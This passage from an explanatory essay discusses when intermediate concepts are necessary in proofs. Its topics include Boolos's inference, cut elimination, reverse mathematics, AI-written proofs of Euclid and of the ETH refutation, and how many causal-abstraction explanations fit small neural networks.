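This proof never calculates f(5, 5). It would also work for f(6, 6), with one extra step to show that 6 is in N. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, notes that the second-order proof fills less than a page even without abbreviations.

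N does extremely well on the length test, but the rest of the proof can vary. Ketland used the proof assistant Isabelle to check two versions, one with eighteen lemmas and one with fourteen. Both define N as above but use different supporting definitions.

### What automated provers need to be told

A program that searches for proofs may not find N, however useful N is. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to automated provers for higher-order logic, which extends second-order logic to sets of sets and beyond. None could solve it unaided. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and the other of the condition that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. With a limit of 300 seconds, the prover E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. When the researchers combined the two definitions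 into one, only E succeeded, in 0.3 seconds.

The provers worked out all the lemmas themselves, which surprised the researchers. *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a related experiment. The automatic search runs out of time without the definitions, but succeeds with either the pair or a single definition that combines them.

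Such programs mostly build their proofs from parts of the problem they receive, and N isn't one of those parts. The 2022 paper includes a possible remedy. When a problem contains a function defined step by step, as f is, a prover could routinely define the inductive sets and check whether the function's values belong to all of them. If this works, a prover can arrive at N from the form of the premises, without special insight. But as of October 2026, provers of this kind still generally didn't introduce the definitions they needed, according to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026). These results don't extend to systems based on language models. Boolos's proof has been in print since 1987, so his inference would be a poor test of whether such a system could invent N.

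Boolos concluded that standard first-order systems can't be a good model of how we recognize what follows from what, because we see at once that the inference is valid. Ketland gives a more everyday example. If 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Most people find this obvious, but Ketland estimates that a first-order proof that avoids numbers and sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols.

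### Removing a lemma step by step

N belongs to second-order logic. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen discovered a general method for removing lemmas within first-order logic. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut, which joins a proof of the lemma to a proof that assumes it. Gentzen proved that any proof in pure first-order logic can be turned into one without cuts.

For example, suppose we want to prove that 5 has D, using only the premises that 1 has D and that D passes to successors. We could first prove the lemma "for every x, if x has D, then x + 2 has D", by using the successor premise twice. We could then apply the lemma to 1 and to 3. Gentzen's method removes the lemma in four stages:

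1. Copy the lemma's proof, so that each of the two uses has its own copy.
2. Replace x with 1 in one copy and with 3 in the other. The copies now prove "if 1 has D, then 3 has D" and "if 3 has D, then 5 has D".
3. Remove the "if". The first copy assumes that 1 has D and derives that 3 has D. We have a premise that 1 has D, so we can put it in place of the assumption. We treat the other copy in the same way, once we have shown that 3 has D.
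4. The only lemmas left are simple statements such as "3 has D". Connect the derivation of each one directly to the place that uses it.

The resulting proof goes from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5, one successor at a time, and no longer contains the statement about adding 2. Every statement left is part of a premise or the conclusion, perhaps with a particular number in place of x. Carbone and Semmes explain in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* that all cut-free proofs have this feature, called the subformula property. The property makes proofs easier to search for because it limits the statements a program has to consider.

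Copying can make a proof much longer. The lemma about adding 2 doesn't shorten the proof here, but we could use it twice to prove a lemma about adding 4, use that one twice to prove a lemma about adding 8, and continue up to a lemma about adding 1,024. Proving these ten lemmas and then showing that 1,025 has D takes 21 applications of a premise or lemma in total. Without the lemmas, it takes 1,024.

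More complicated lemmas, with "for every" and "there is" nested inside one another, can shorten proofs much more. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found sequences of theorems whose proofs become enormously longer when the lemmas are removed. In Orevkov's sequence, the length of the proof with lemmas grows in proportion to k, but every proof without them has a length of at least about 2^2^...^2, a stack of k 2s. Moser and Zach (2006), in *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity*, stress that this growth comes from the proofs themselves, not from Gentzen's method.

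This also indicates why a first-order proof of Boolos's inference would be too long to write even with lemmas, though much shorter than one without them. Removing the lemmas from a proof with m symbols produces, at worst, a proof whose length is roughly a stack of m 2s. But f(5, 5) is itself a stack of 2s, with more than f(4, 4) of them.

In propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "for every", removing lemmas lengthens proofs less, though the increase is still serious. Carbone and Semmes cite results about the principle behind Ketland's houses, that if n + 1 balls go into n boxes, some box contains at least two. The length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with n if lemmas are not allowed, but no faster than some fixed power of n if they are. Even a fixed power can be too much. Ketland mentions an estimated upper limit of n²⁰, which for 99 boxes is about 10⁴⁰.

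### Lemmas in libraries of proofs

Whole libraries of mathematics save space in the same way. Wernhard and Zombori (2025), in *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, study a database of about 44,000 theorems written in Metamath, a language for computer-checked proofs. Expanding every theorem down to the axioms would produce gigantic trees. Giving a theorem a name lets later proofs refer to its tree without repeating it. In one small example, naming a repeated part of a tree reduces the total number of branches from ten to eight, and allowing named patterns with a blank to fill in reduces it to seven. The best lemmas therefore depend partly on which kinds of abbreviation are available.

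Some lemmas in written proofs don't save space. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main library for the proof checker Lean. The intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of mathlib's. Aryal also measured the space saved by proving repeated pieces only once. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving and mathlib's achieved 73%. Among proofs that did not use automatic tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. Finding a concept in a proof is therefore weak evidence that the proof needs it, especially if an AI wrote the proof.

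### When a lemma is unavoidable in a stronger sense

Gentzen's theorem applies to pure logic. Carbone and Semmes point out that the version for arithmetic has to allow infinitely long proofs because of mathematical induction. In a finite proof by induction, it is often impossible to work with the target statement alone.

Suppose we want to prove by induction that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is less than 2 for every n. Assuming this for n is not enough to derive it for n + 1. If we know only that the sum of the first four terms is less than 2, it might be 1.99, and adding 1/25 would take it to 2.03. We can instead prove the stronger statement that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n. This is true when n is 1, and if it is true for n, it is also true for n + 1, because 1/(n + 1)² is less than 1/n − 1/(n + 1). The stronger statement is therefore true for every n, and the original statement follows from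 it.

This induction needs a stronger hypothesis, but not that particular one. An equally simple induction proves that the sum is also at most 5/3 − 2/(2n + 1). The hypothesis has to keep track of how much room is left below 2, but there are at least two ways to do so. The necessity test therefore supports the claim that this role is essential more than the claim that the concept filling it is.

Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman founded in the 1970s, can establish a more specific kind of necessity. Mathematicians in this field derive theorems from axioms as usual, but they also try to derive an axiom from a theorem, using a base theory too weak to prove either. If they succeed, any assumptions that prove the theorem when added to the base theory also prove the axiom.

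A standard base theory guarantees, roughly, only those sets whose members a computer program could identify. According to one theorem, a sequence of real numbers converges if it keeps increasing but never exceeds some fixed number. We can see what this theorem requires by numbering all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and running them side by side. We start with a total of 0 and add 1/2ᵏ whenever program k stops. The total keeps growing but never exceeds 1, so by the theorem it converges to some number c.

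Anyone who knew c could find out which programs ever stop. Suppose c is 0.7 and the total has reached 0.69. If program 6 stopped later, it would add 1/64, which is more than the remaining 0.01. So if program 6 hasn't stopped yet, it never will. The same reasoning works for any program, if we wait until the total is close enough to c. The theorem thus gives us the set of programs that stop, although Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Applied to other lists, the argument yields an axiom called arithmetical comprehension, by which the numbers with a given property form a set whenever we can define the property by referring only to numbers and sets we already have.

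Every proof of the convergence theorem over this base theory must therefore use assumptions at least as strong as that axiom. It needn't use the axiom itself, because an equivalent assumption would also work. The result also depends on the base theory. In ordinary set theory, which already proves arithmetical comprehension, the theorem needs no extra assumption.

### Good reasons without short proofs

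Mathematicians often expect that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization, has since proposed a computational version.

*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (DeDeo, 2024) describes how Gowers applies the principle to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and the distribution of primes suggests that it holds beyond that. A counterexample would be an extraordinary coincidence with no apparent reason behind it. Gowers takes this as grounds for believing the conjecture.

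If the conjecture failed for some number n with a thousand digits, one could prove this by checking that n − p is not prime for every prime p below n. The proof would have more than 10⁹⁹⁵ cases, and DeDeo thinks it clearly wouldn't be the kind of reason Gowers means. DeDeo therefore considers a weaker version of the principle, in which a striking truth must have a reasonably short proof, meaning that the length of the proof grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the statement.

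This leads to a conflict with the theory of computation. A tautology is a propositional formula that is true whether its variables are true or false. If a common assumption is correct, then in every proof system many tautologies have no reasonably short proof, and adding a few axioms doesn't help. It would then be odd if the truths mathematicians came across nearly always had short proofs.

DeDeo considers two main ways to avoid the problem. One is to stop equating good reasons with short proofs. DeDeo's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2024. Mathematicians had reasons to believe it because it would explain so much in apparently unrelated fields. But such reasons don't guarantee that a reasonably short proof exists. DeDeo also sees a drawback to separating good reasons from short proofs. Mathematicians use their sense of what is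 true to choose which lemmas to attempt, and a lemma that nobody can prove is of little use to them.

The other option is to treat the principle as a rule of thumb that guides mathematicians towards provable truths. DeDeo adds that introducing new concepts can't much shorten the proofs of the hardest tautologies. For these tautologies, the length test wouldn't single out any intermediate concept.

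The assumption behind the conflict is that NP differs from coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. An assignment that makes a formula false is a short certificate that the formula is not a tautology. As Carbone and Semmes explain, if every tautology also had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be equal. Most specialists think they differ, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved it. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is a more famous open question.

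Part of DeDeo's argument holds without the assumption. No algorithm can decide which first-order statements are logically valid, so no computable function of a valid statement's length limits the length of its shortest proof. Some short statements therefore have only extremely long proofs. But DeDeo needs such statements to be common, and this result doesn't show how common they are.

Boolos's inference is another reason not to equate good reasons with short proofs. There is an excellent reason for its conclusion, which can be given as a short proof in second-order logic but not in first-order logic. Some short proofs also aren't good reasons, as the sixteen divisions in the calculator example show.

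### A proof system and a budget for a network

Whether a concept is unavoidable therefore depends on which steps a proof may use and how long it may be. If the proof could be any length, we could prove Boolos's conclusion without N.

For a network, the proof system corresponds to the operations and background facts that an explanation may use without explaining them further. The budget corresponds to the amount of work that people or computers can do to write and check the explanation. The permitted error also matters, because a less accurate explanation can be shorter. Some researchers already use proof length to compare explanations of small networks.

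The cut-free way to establish what a network does is to run it on every input. That is easy for the eight rows of the parity table, but for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels it would take about 10²³⁶ runs. A claim about all of those images needs a shorter argument. The permitted operations will affect which intermediate concepts that argument uses, just as they affect the choice between the detectors, the running parity and the count.

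Reverse mathematics also has a counterpart. The network that outputs the remainder of a calculator number gives a different remainder for each of the 37 possible imbalances, so its output determines the imbalance. Any set of features that determines the output must therefore also determine the imbalance, though perhaps in a form that is hard to recognize. If the network only had to output whether 37 divides the number, its features would only have to determine whether the imbalance was 0.

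## Euclid's Elements proved again by AI: which lemmas recur

Gentzen's method shows that a prover can do without lemmas in principle, but not which lemmas provers use when free to choose. One way to find out is to collect many proofs of the same theorems and see which lemmas recur. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, used language models to do this for Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook from about 300 BC. Its thirteen books derive 465 propositions from 132 definitions, five postulates and five common notions. The postulates are assumptions about geometry, such as that a straight line can join any two points. The common notions are more general, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

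### How the study worked

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. A separate instance of the model worked on each proposition. It received the statement and a list of what it could cite, which included every definition, postulate, common notion and earlier proposition. It wrote a proof and listed everything it had cited, without seeing Euclid's proof or any other attempt. For Euclid's own proofs, the researchers used the citations recorded in Thomas Heath's English translation.

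The researchers measured the overlap between two citation lists by dividing the number of statements on both lists by the number on at least one. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

Two proofs can follow the same route and still have a low overlap, because one cites small steps that the other leaves unstated. The researchers therefore had an AI judge sort the proofs into four classes:

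- Perfect match: the model cites exactly what Euclid cites.
- Granularity difference: both proofs pass through the same key intermediate conclusions, but cite them in more or less detail.
- Path difference: the model's proof is valid but passes through different key conclusions.
- Error: the model's proof has a logical defect.

A further automated check looked for impossible figures, such as a point in two places at once. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 29 apparent errors in the Opus runs and confirmed 26. The model corrected the proofs containing those errors after reading a summary of what had gone wrong. The same two researchers also accepted all 18 of the randomly chosen path differences they reviewed, though they found four borderline.

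| Proofs by | Perfect match | Granularity difference | Path difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, run A | 22 | 324 | 119 |
| Opus 4.6, run B | 18 | 325 | 122 |
| Opus 4.6, run C | 24 | 303 | 138 |
| Fable 5.1 | 28 | 403 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 295 | 161 |

Most of the proofs follow Euclid's route, but the share that departs from it ranges from 7% of propositions for Fable to 35% for GPT-6 Astra. Departures are also more common where Euclid's proof is long, since a longer proof has more steps at which another proof can diverge. In the Opus runs, they rise from 10% among the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% among those with the longest.

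These counts depend heavily on the AI judge. The human reviewers accepted 18 out of 18 path differences, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. They did not check the granularity differences, which are the largest class, and the counts for Fable and GPT-6 Astra come from the AI judge alone. The judge also had to decide which conclusions in each proof were "key", so the sorting relies on a judgement about which steps are essential, the question we would like the study to help settle.

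### What the models cite

Two Opus runs overlap by about 0.68 on average, while an Opus run and Euclid overlap by about 0.37. Since the higher figure comes from three runs of one model, it mainly shows that Opus is consistent. Li and colleagues report that different models also tend to resemble one another more than they resemble Euclid.

Opus's runs are less consistent in where they depart from Euclid's route. Before the researchers corrected the errors, 186 propositions had a path difference in at least one Opus run, but only 67 had one in all three. Those 67 may not show a recurring alternative, because the three proofs can differ from one another as well as from Euclid's.

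Opus makes about 3,575 citations per run, compared with Euclid's 1,889. About 40% of Opus's citations go to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. That is about 1,430 citations for Opus and 250 for Euclid. Opus also cites earlier propositions more often, about 2,150 times to Euclid's 1,640, though this increase is much smaller. These totals suggest that Opus doesn't rely less on earlier theorems, even though they make up a smaller share of its citations.

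Some of this increase probably comes from a difference in citation practice. Heath's record cites only 60 of the 142 definitions, postulates and common notions. Euclid almost certainly relied on many of the others without mentioning them, whereas the models had instructions to list everything they used.

Bookkeeping doesn't account for all of the differences, because even when the models cite propositions, they cite earlier ones than Euclid does. Li and colleagues took the statements in the path differences that only the model cited and checked whether each was upstream of the human proof. A statement is upstream if Euclid's proof depends on it, either directly or through a chain of citations. On average, 47% of Opus's extra citations were upstream. The figure was similar for Fable (53%) and GPT-6 Astra (48%), and it remained at 45% for Opus when the researchers counted only propositions.

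The researchers infer that a model often works through the steps of a lemma that Euclid would simply cite. The dependencies among the cited statements also support this. In 77% of the path differences, at least one of the statements that only the model cites depends on another, compared with 30% for the statements that only Euclid cites. The gap is partly due to the model's longer lists, but it persists when the researchers compare only lists of three or more.

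However, slightly more than half of the extra citations are not upstream of Euclid's proof, so the models also use results that his proof doesn't need at any level. It is also hard to judge whether 47% is high without knowing how much of the *Elements* is upstream of a typical proof. Late propositions depend on many earlier ones, so even a random selection of citations would include some of them.

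### One proposition, two routes

The human and AI citation lists for Proposition 5.18 have nothing in common. The proposition states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. For example, 3 is to 2 as 6 is to 4, so 5 is to 2 as 10 is to 4. If the ratios were fractions, we could prove this by adding 1 to both sides of a/b = c/d. But Euclid's theory also has to cover lengths whose ratio is not a fraction, such as the diagonal and side of a square.

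Definition 5.5 deals with such cases by comparing multiples. Under this definition, a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma and mc are both greater than, both equal to, or both less than nb and nd respectively.

Euclid's proof cites three earlier propositions:

- 5.11: ratios that are the same as a third ratio are the same as each other.
- 5.14: if a is to b as c is to d, and a is greater than c, then b is greater than d.
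- 5.17: if a + b is to b as c + d is to d, then a is to b as c is to d.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a + b is to b as c + d is to some magnitude e, and that e is less than d. By 5.17, a is to b as c + d − e is to e. We are given that a is to b as c is to d, so by 5.11, c + d − e is to e as c is to d. Since e is less than d, c + d − e is greater than c, so by 5.14, e is greater than d. This is a contradiction, and a similar argument works if e is greater than d.

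The AI proof returns to Definition 5.5 and verifies the result directly. We can do this by comparing m(a + b) with nb:

1. If n is no greater than m, then mb is already at least nb, so m(a + b) is greater than nb. In the same way, m(c + d) is greater than nd.
2. If n is greater than m, take mb from both sides, which leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. Since a is to b as c is to d, mc compares with (n − m)d in the same way. Adding md to both sides shows that m(c + d) compares with nd in the same way too.

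Euclid's proof depends on Definition 5.5 indirectly, through 5.11 and 5.17, which he proves from it. Expanding these lemmas by cut elimination would copy their proofs into his argument but leave the contradiction and the magnitude e in place. The direct proof needs neither, so it isn't just an expanded version of Euclid's. A model's proof can therefore cite something that the human proof depends on indirectly and still be a different argument.

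Comparing citations would also miss an essential part of Euclid's argument in this example. His proof assumes that the magnitude e exists, as Robert Simson objected in the eighteenth century, but its three citations don't establish this.

### From recurrence to necessity

Even if all three models used the same lemma, that would not show that the lemma is necessary. Euclid is among the most widely reproduced authors in mathematics, so the models' training data almost certainly included the *Elements*. A model that uses the same lemma as Euclid may be reproducing a memorized proof. Departures from Euclid are more informative, though a model could have learned those from a modern textbook.

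The set-up also limited how much the proofs could differ. The researchers fixed the 465 statements and their order in advance, so every model chose its lemmas from the same list. A model could prove an unlisted fact within a proof, but it couldn't cite that fact in later proofs or reorganize the subject around it. Each instance proved only one proposition, so its task didn't require intermediate results that would be useful elsewhere.

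The way the models received the list may also have mattered. In further experiments with GPT-6 Astra, telling the model to prefer established propositions had almost no effect, but giving it access to the statements of theorems from earlier books brought its citations slightly closer to Euclid's. If the models in the main runs had to recall some of those statements from memory, that would have encouraged them to use definitions instead. Recall can't be the whole explanation, because foundations still made up 42 to 48% of GPT-6 Astra's citations.

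Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an assumption is necessary for a theorem without comparing proofs. In hyperbolic geometry, for example, all of Euclid's postulates hold except the fifth, which is about when two lines meet, and Pythagoras' theorem fails. Any proof of the theorem must therefore use the fifth postulate or another assumption that rules out hyperbolic geometry. Euclid's own proof uses the postulate only indirectly, through lemmas about parallel lines, so a list of the proof's direct citations would not show the postulate's importance.

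### Several refutations of one hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, so researchers could compare AI proofs of a new result. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables, each true or false, can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list. A typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0.

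The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Ignoring less important factors, the running time is 2 raised to a constant multiple of n log log n/√(log n). As n grows, this exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main method in OpenAI's paper with a small example. Five of the eight assignments to x, y and z satisfy both "x or y" and "y or z", but we can't count the solutions for each clause separately and multiply, because the clauses share y.

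The method replaces y in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is an adjustable number. With true as 1 and false as 0, "p or q" has the value 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). We multiply the values of the two clauses and sum over all eight assignments, which gives 5 − 2T. At T = 0, the clauses are unchanged and the total is the true count, 5. At T = 1, the second clause contains only z, so the problem splits into two parts, one with 3 solutions and one with 1, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Since the total is linear in T with slope −2, we can work back from 3 to 5.

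For large problems, the total follows a more complicated curve. The algorithm computes the curve's height and rates of change at values of T where the problem nearly splits, then uses these to reconstruct the height at T = 0. An appendix to OpenAI's paper gets a better bound by combining small tables of numbers along a network, without adjusting T this way.

Anthropic's proof also uses a network of tables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that each link requires two tables to agree on some shared bits. The algorithm rewrites groups of these requirements as sums of simpler terms, some with minus signs. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the smaller network.

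By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the proof, giving up the best bounds to do so. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof in November, which they describe as elementary and self-contained.

The clearest common idea is to count the satisfying assignments instead of only looking for one, as both of OpenAI's methods and Anthropic's algorithm do. Mazor and Pass's proof appears to do the same, since *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) gives its title as *Counting from geographic information retrieval*. At a more abstract level, OpenAI's main method and Anthropic's both replace a complicated sum with easier ones, then add and subtract these to recover the exact count. But they do this with different devices, just as different induction hypotheses in the previous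 section could track the room left below 2.

Counting satisfying assignments is more than the refutation requires, since the hypothesis is only about whether one exists. But counting makes the algebra possible, because one can add and subtract counts but not yes-or-no answers. These proofs don't rule out a fast algorithm that decides without counting. The later proofs followed the originals, so they are not independent rediscoveries. They provide a different kind of evidence, because someone simplifying a proof has a reason to drop any idea that isn't needed.

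Dias and Lima prove a limit on one version of OpenAI's main method. To cut a link between two parts of the problem, a variable's weight must fall from 1 at T = 0 to 0 at some other value of T. A polynomial can equal zero at only a few values, so the method can't cut many links everywhere it needs to. In their model of running time, this version therefore needs at least 2^(c√n) steps on most random problems with enough clauses. The limit applies to every algorithm of this form, including ones nobody has written. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's other methods, so it shows only what is unavoidable within this approach.

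Checking a proof may not reveal which of its steps matter. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow remembers checking every step of a difficult proof as a student in 1985 but being unable to explain its intuition. Fortnow understood the result only years later, while writing a different proof with Sophie Laplante. The length of a step may not show its importance either. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that an AI-written proof covers routine preparation at length but introduces its central technical idea without emphasis.

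Chen (2026), in *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise*, describes a more deliberate search for the steps that matter. An AI system drafted the book's long proofs, adding a new estimate whenever it met an obstacle. Chen then had the system check its arguments for recurring constructions and indispensable assumptions. Chen expects many of the estimates to merge or disappear once people understand the proof, but the search did not shorten the first version of the book. Chen considers a principle that recurs within the proof only a candidate. It should also explain why several steps belong together and make a second problem easier, which is close to the reach test.

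The exponential time hypothesis shows how misleading recurrence can be. Researchers assumed it in hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, to show that other problems are hard. It was false, but their conclusions may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of deriving such results still works with a weaker assumption, which rules out only algorithms for 3-SAT that take at most about 2^(n^(1 − ε)) steps for some fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms are much slower than that.

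## Networks that add three numbers or compute XOR: when several explanations pass the same test

Researchers have to infer a network's intermediate steps, whereas a reader can see which lemmas a written proof uses. They often do this by proposing a simple algorithm and testing whether parts of the network play the roles of its variables. The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that adds three numbers and has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. One might guess that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in L3, and then adds the third number.

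### Copying a value from one run into another

An interchange intervention tests this guess by mixing two runs:

1. Work through the proposed algorithm on [1, 3, 5]. The partial sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Do the same for [4, 5, 6]. The partial sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to [1, 3, 5], replace the partial sum 4 with 9, and finish the calculation. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on both inputs, copy the value of L3 from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5], and let the network finish.

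If the network outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 holds the partial sum. Other guesses about L3 mostly predict other outputs.

| What L3 holds | Output after copying |
|---|---|
| First number plus second | 14 |
| First number plus third | 13 |
| Second number plus third | 12 |
| First number only | 12 |
| Second number only | 11 |
| Third number only | 10 |
| Total of all three | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

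An output of 12 could mean either that L3 holds only the first number or that it holds the sum of the other two. Copying L3 from a run on [2, 3, 5] would distinguish these, because the output would be 10 in the first case and 9 in the second. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

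An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables always have the same effect as the corresponding interventions on the network. A researcher needs an alignment to specify which interventions correspond. In the simplest kind, each variable gets its own group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into the variable's value. The alignment has to specify where each variable is in the network because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, matching effects alone don't show this.

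Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four objects. The task is to say whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. In a network they built by hand, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ represent the first two objects, another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with 0. If the first two objects match, both neurons are 0. Otherwise exactly one is positive. The rule "true if the two neurons are equal" therefore translates their activations into the variable "the first pair matches".

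An algorithm's variables usually match groups of neurons less neatly in trained networks. In earlier work on the same task, Geiger and others found a match in a trained network only after rotating the activation space, which amounts to reading directions instead of single neurons. An alignment can therefore include an alignment map, which recodes a layer's activations. The map has to be reversible, so that a researcher can recode the activations, replace one part, and convert the result back.

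It is not obvious which recodings to allow. Suppose a circuit compares the first pair of objects and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four. No part of it compares the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree, so a simple recoding of those two values produces the missing comparison. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we should say that this circuit implements the algorithm with two comparisons.

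### Counting the explanations of XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers counted 56 formulas for XOR, made from AND, OR and NOT, that a network of this depth could implement.

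They searched in two directions. They first went from circuits to interpretations, listing every possible circuit in the network and running each one with everything else removed. Of these, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of the 85 layer by layer, listing the logic gates that would fit each neuron's activations. For example, a neuron that adds the two bits holds 0 for the input 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. It looks like OR if we count every value above 0 as true, and like AND if we count only 2 as true. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

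Interventions can rule out some interpretations that fit the activations. Suppose the last hidden layer of an XOR network has two neurons, p and q, and the output is 3p − 2q, where anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Input | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We could read p as OR and q as AND, or the other way round. Either way, the output is "OR but not AND". We can test which reading is right by copying q from the run on 11 into the run on 01. The output should become 0 if q is AND, because q changes from false to true, but stay at 1 if q is OR, because q was already true. The network computes 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3, which counts as 0, so q is AND.

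But more than one explanation can pass an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues started with two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could play the roles of their intermediate gates, testing each alignment with interchange interventions. After leaving out redundant versions, they found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each formula. The test therefore supported two algorithms in the same network and didn't show where either of them was.

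Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap a lot, because a perfect circuit stays perfect if we add a neuron that makes no difference. The count of interpretations, however, may be too low, because the search missed any gate that is spread over several neurons.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further.

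Listing every circuit in a realistic network is impossible, but searching part of the network can still show that there are many. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these forms a circuit for the whole network when joined to all the earlier layers.

### An alignment map that can match almost anything

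The alignments in the XOR search used groups of neurons as they were. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions, provided the interventions only use values that come from other runs:

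- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is true of sentences and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable one of its own and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

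We can see why this works in the adding network if we restrict its inputs to whole numbers. Because different inputs produce different activations, a map can recode each layer so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. The coordinate that supposedly holds the partial sum then contains all three numbers, from which we can compute the partial sum.

Suppose we copy this coordinate from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5]. One coordinate now identifies one input and the rest identify another. No real input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations the map converts it into. We can pick unused activations that make the network output 14, as the original guess predicts. To support the theory that the network starts by adding the second and third numbers, we can instead pick activations that lead to 12. Either way, the test succeeds because we built the predicted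 output into the map. There are always enough unused activations, because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many activations that lead to a given output.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem about physical systems. If we can match physical states to computational states almost however we like, almost anything can count as performing almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues note that such arguments convinced many philosophers that a stricter definition was needed.

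The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps by training. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which suggested that the third layer no longer contained the comparisons in a simple form. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared and IIA was close to perfect. Non-linear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

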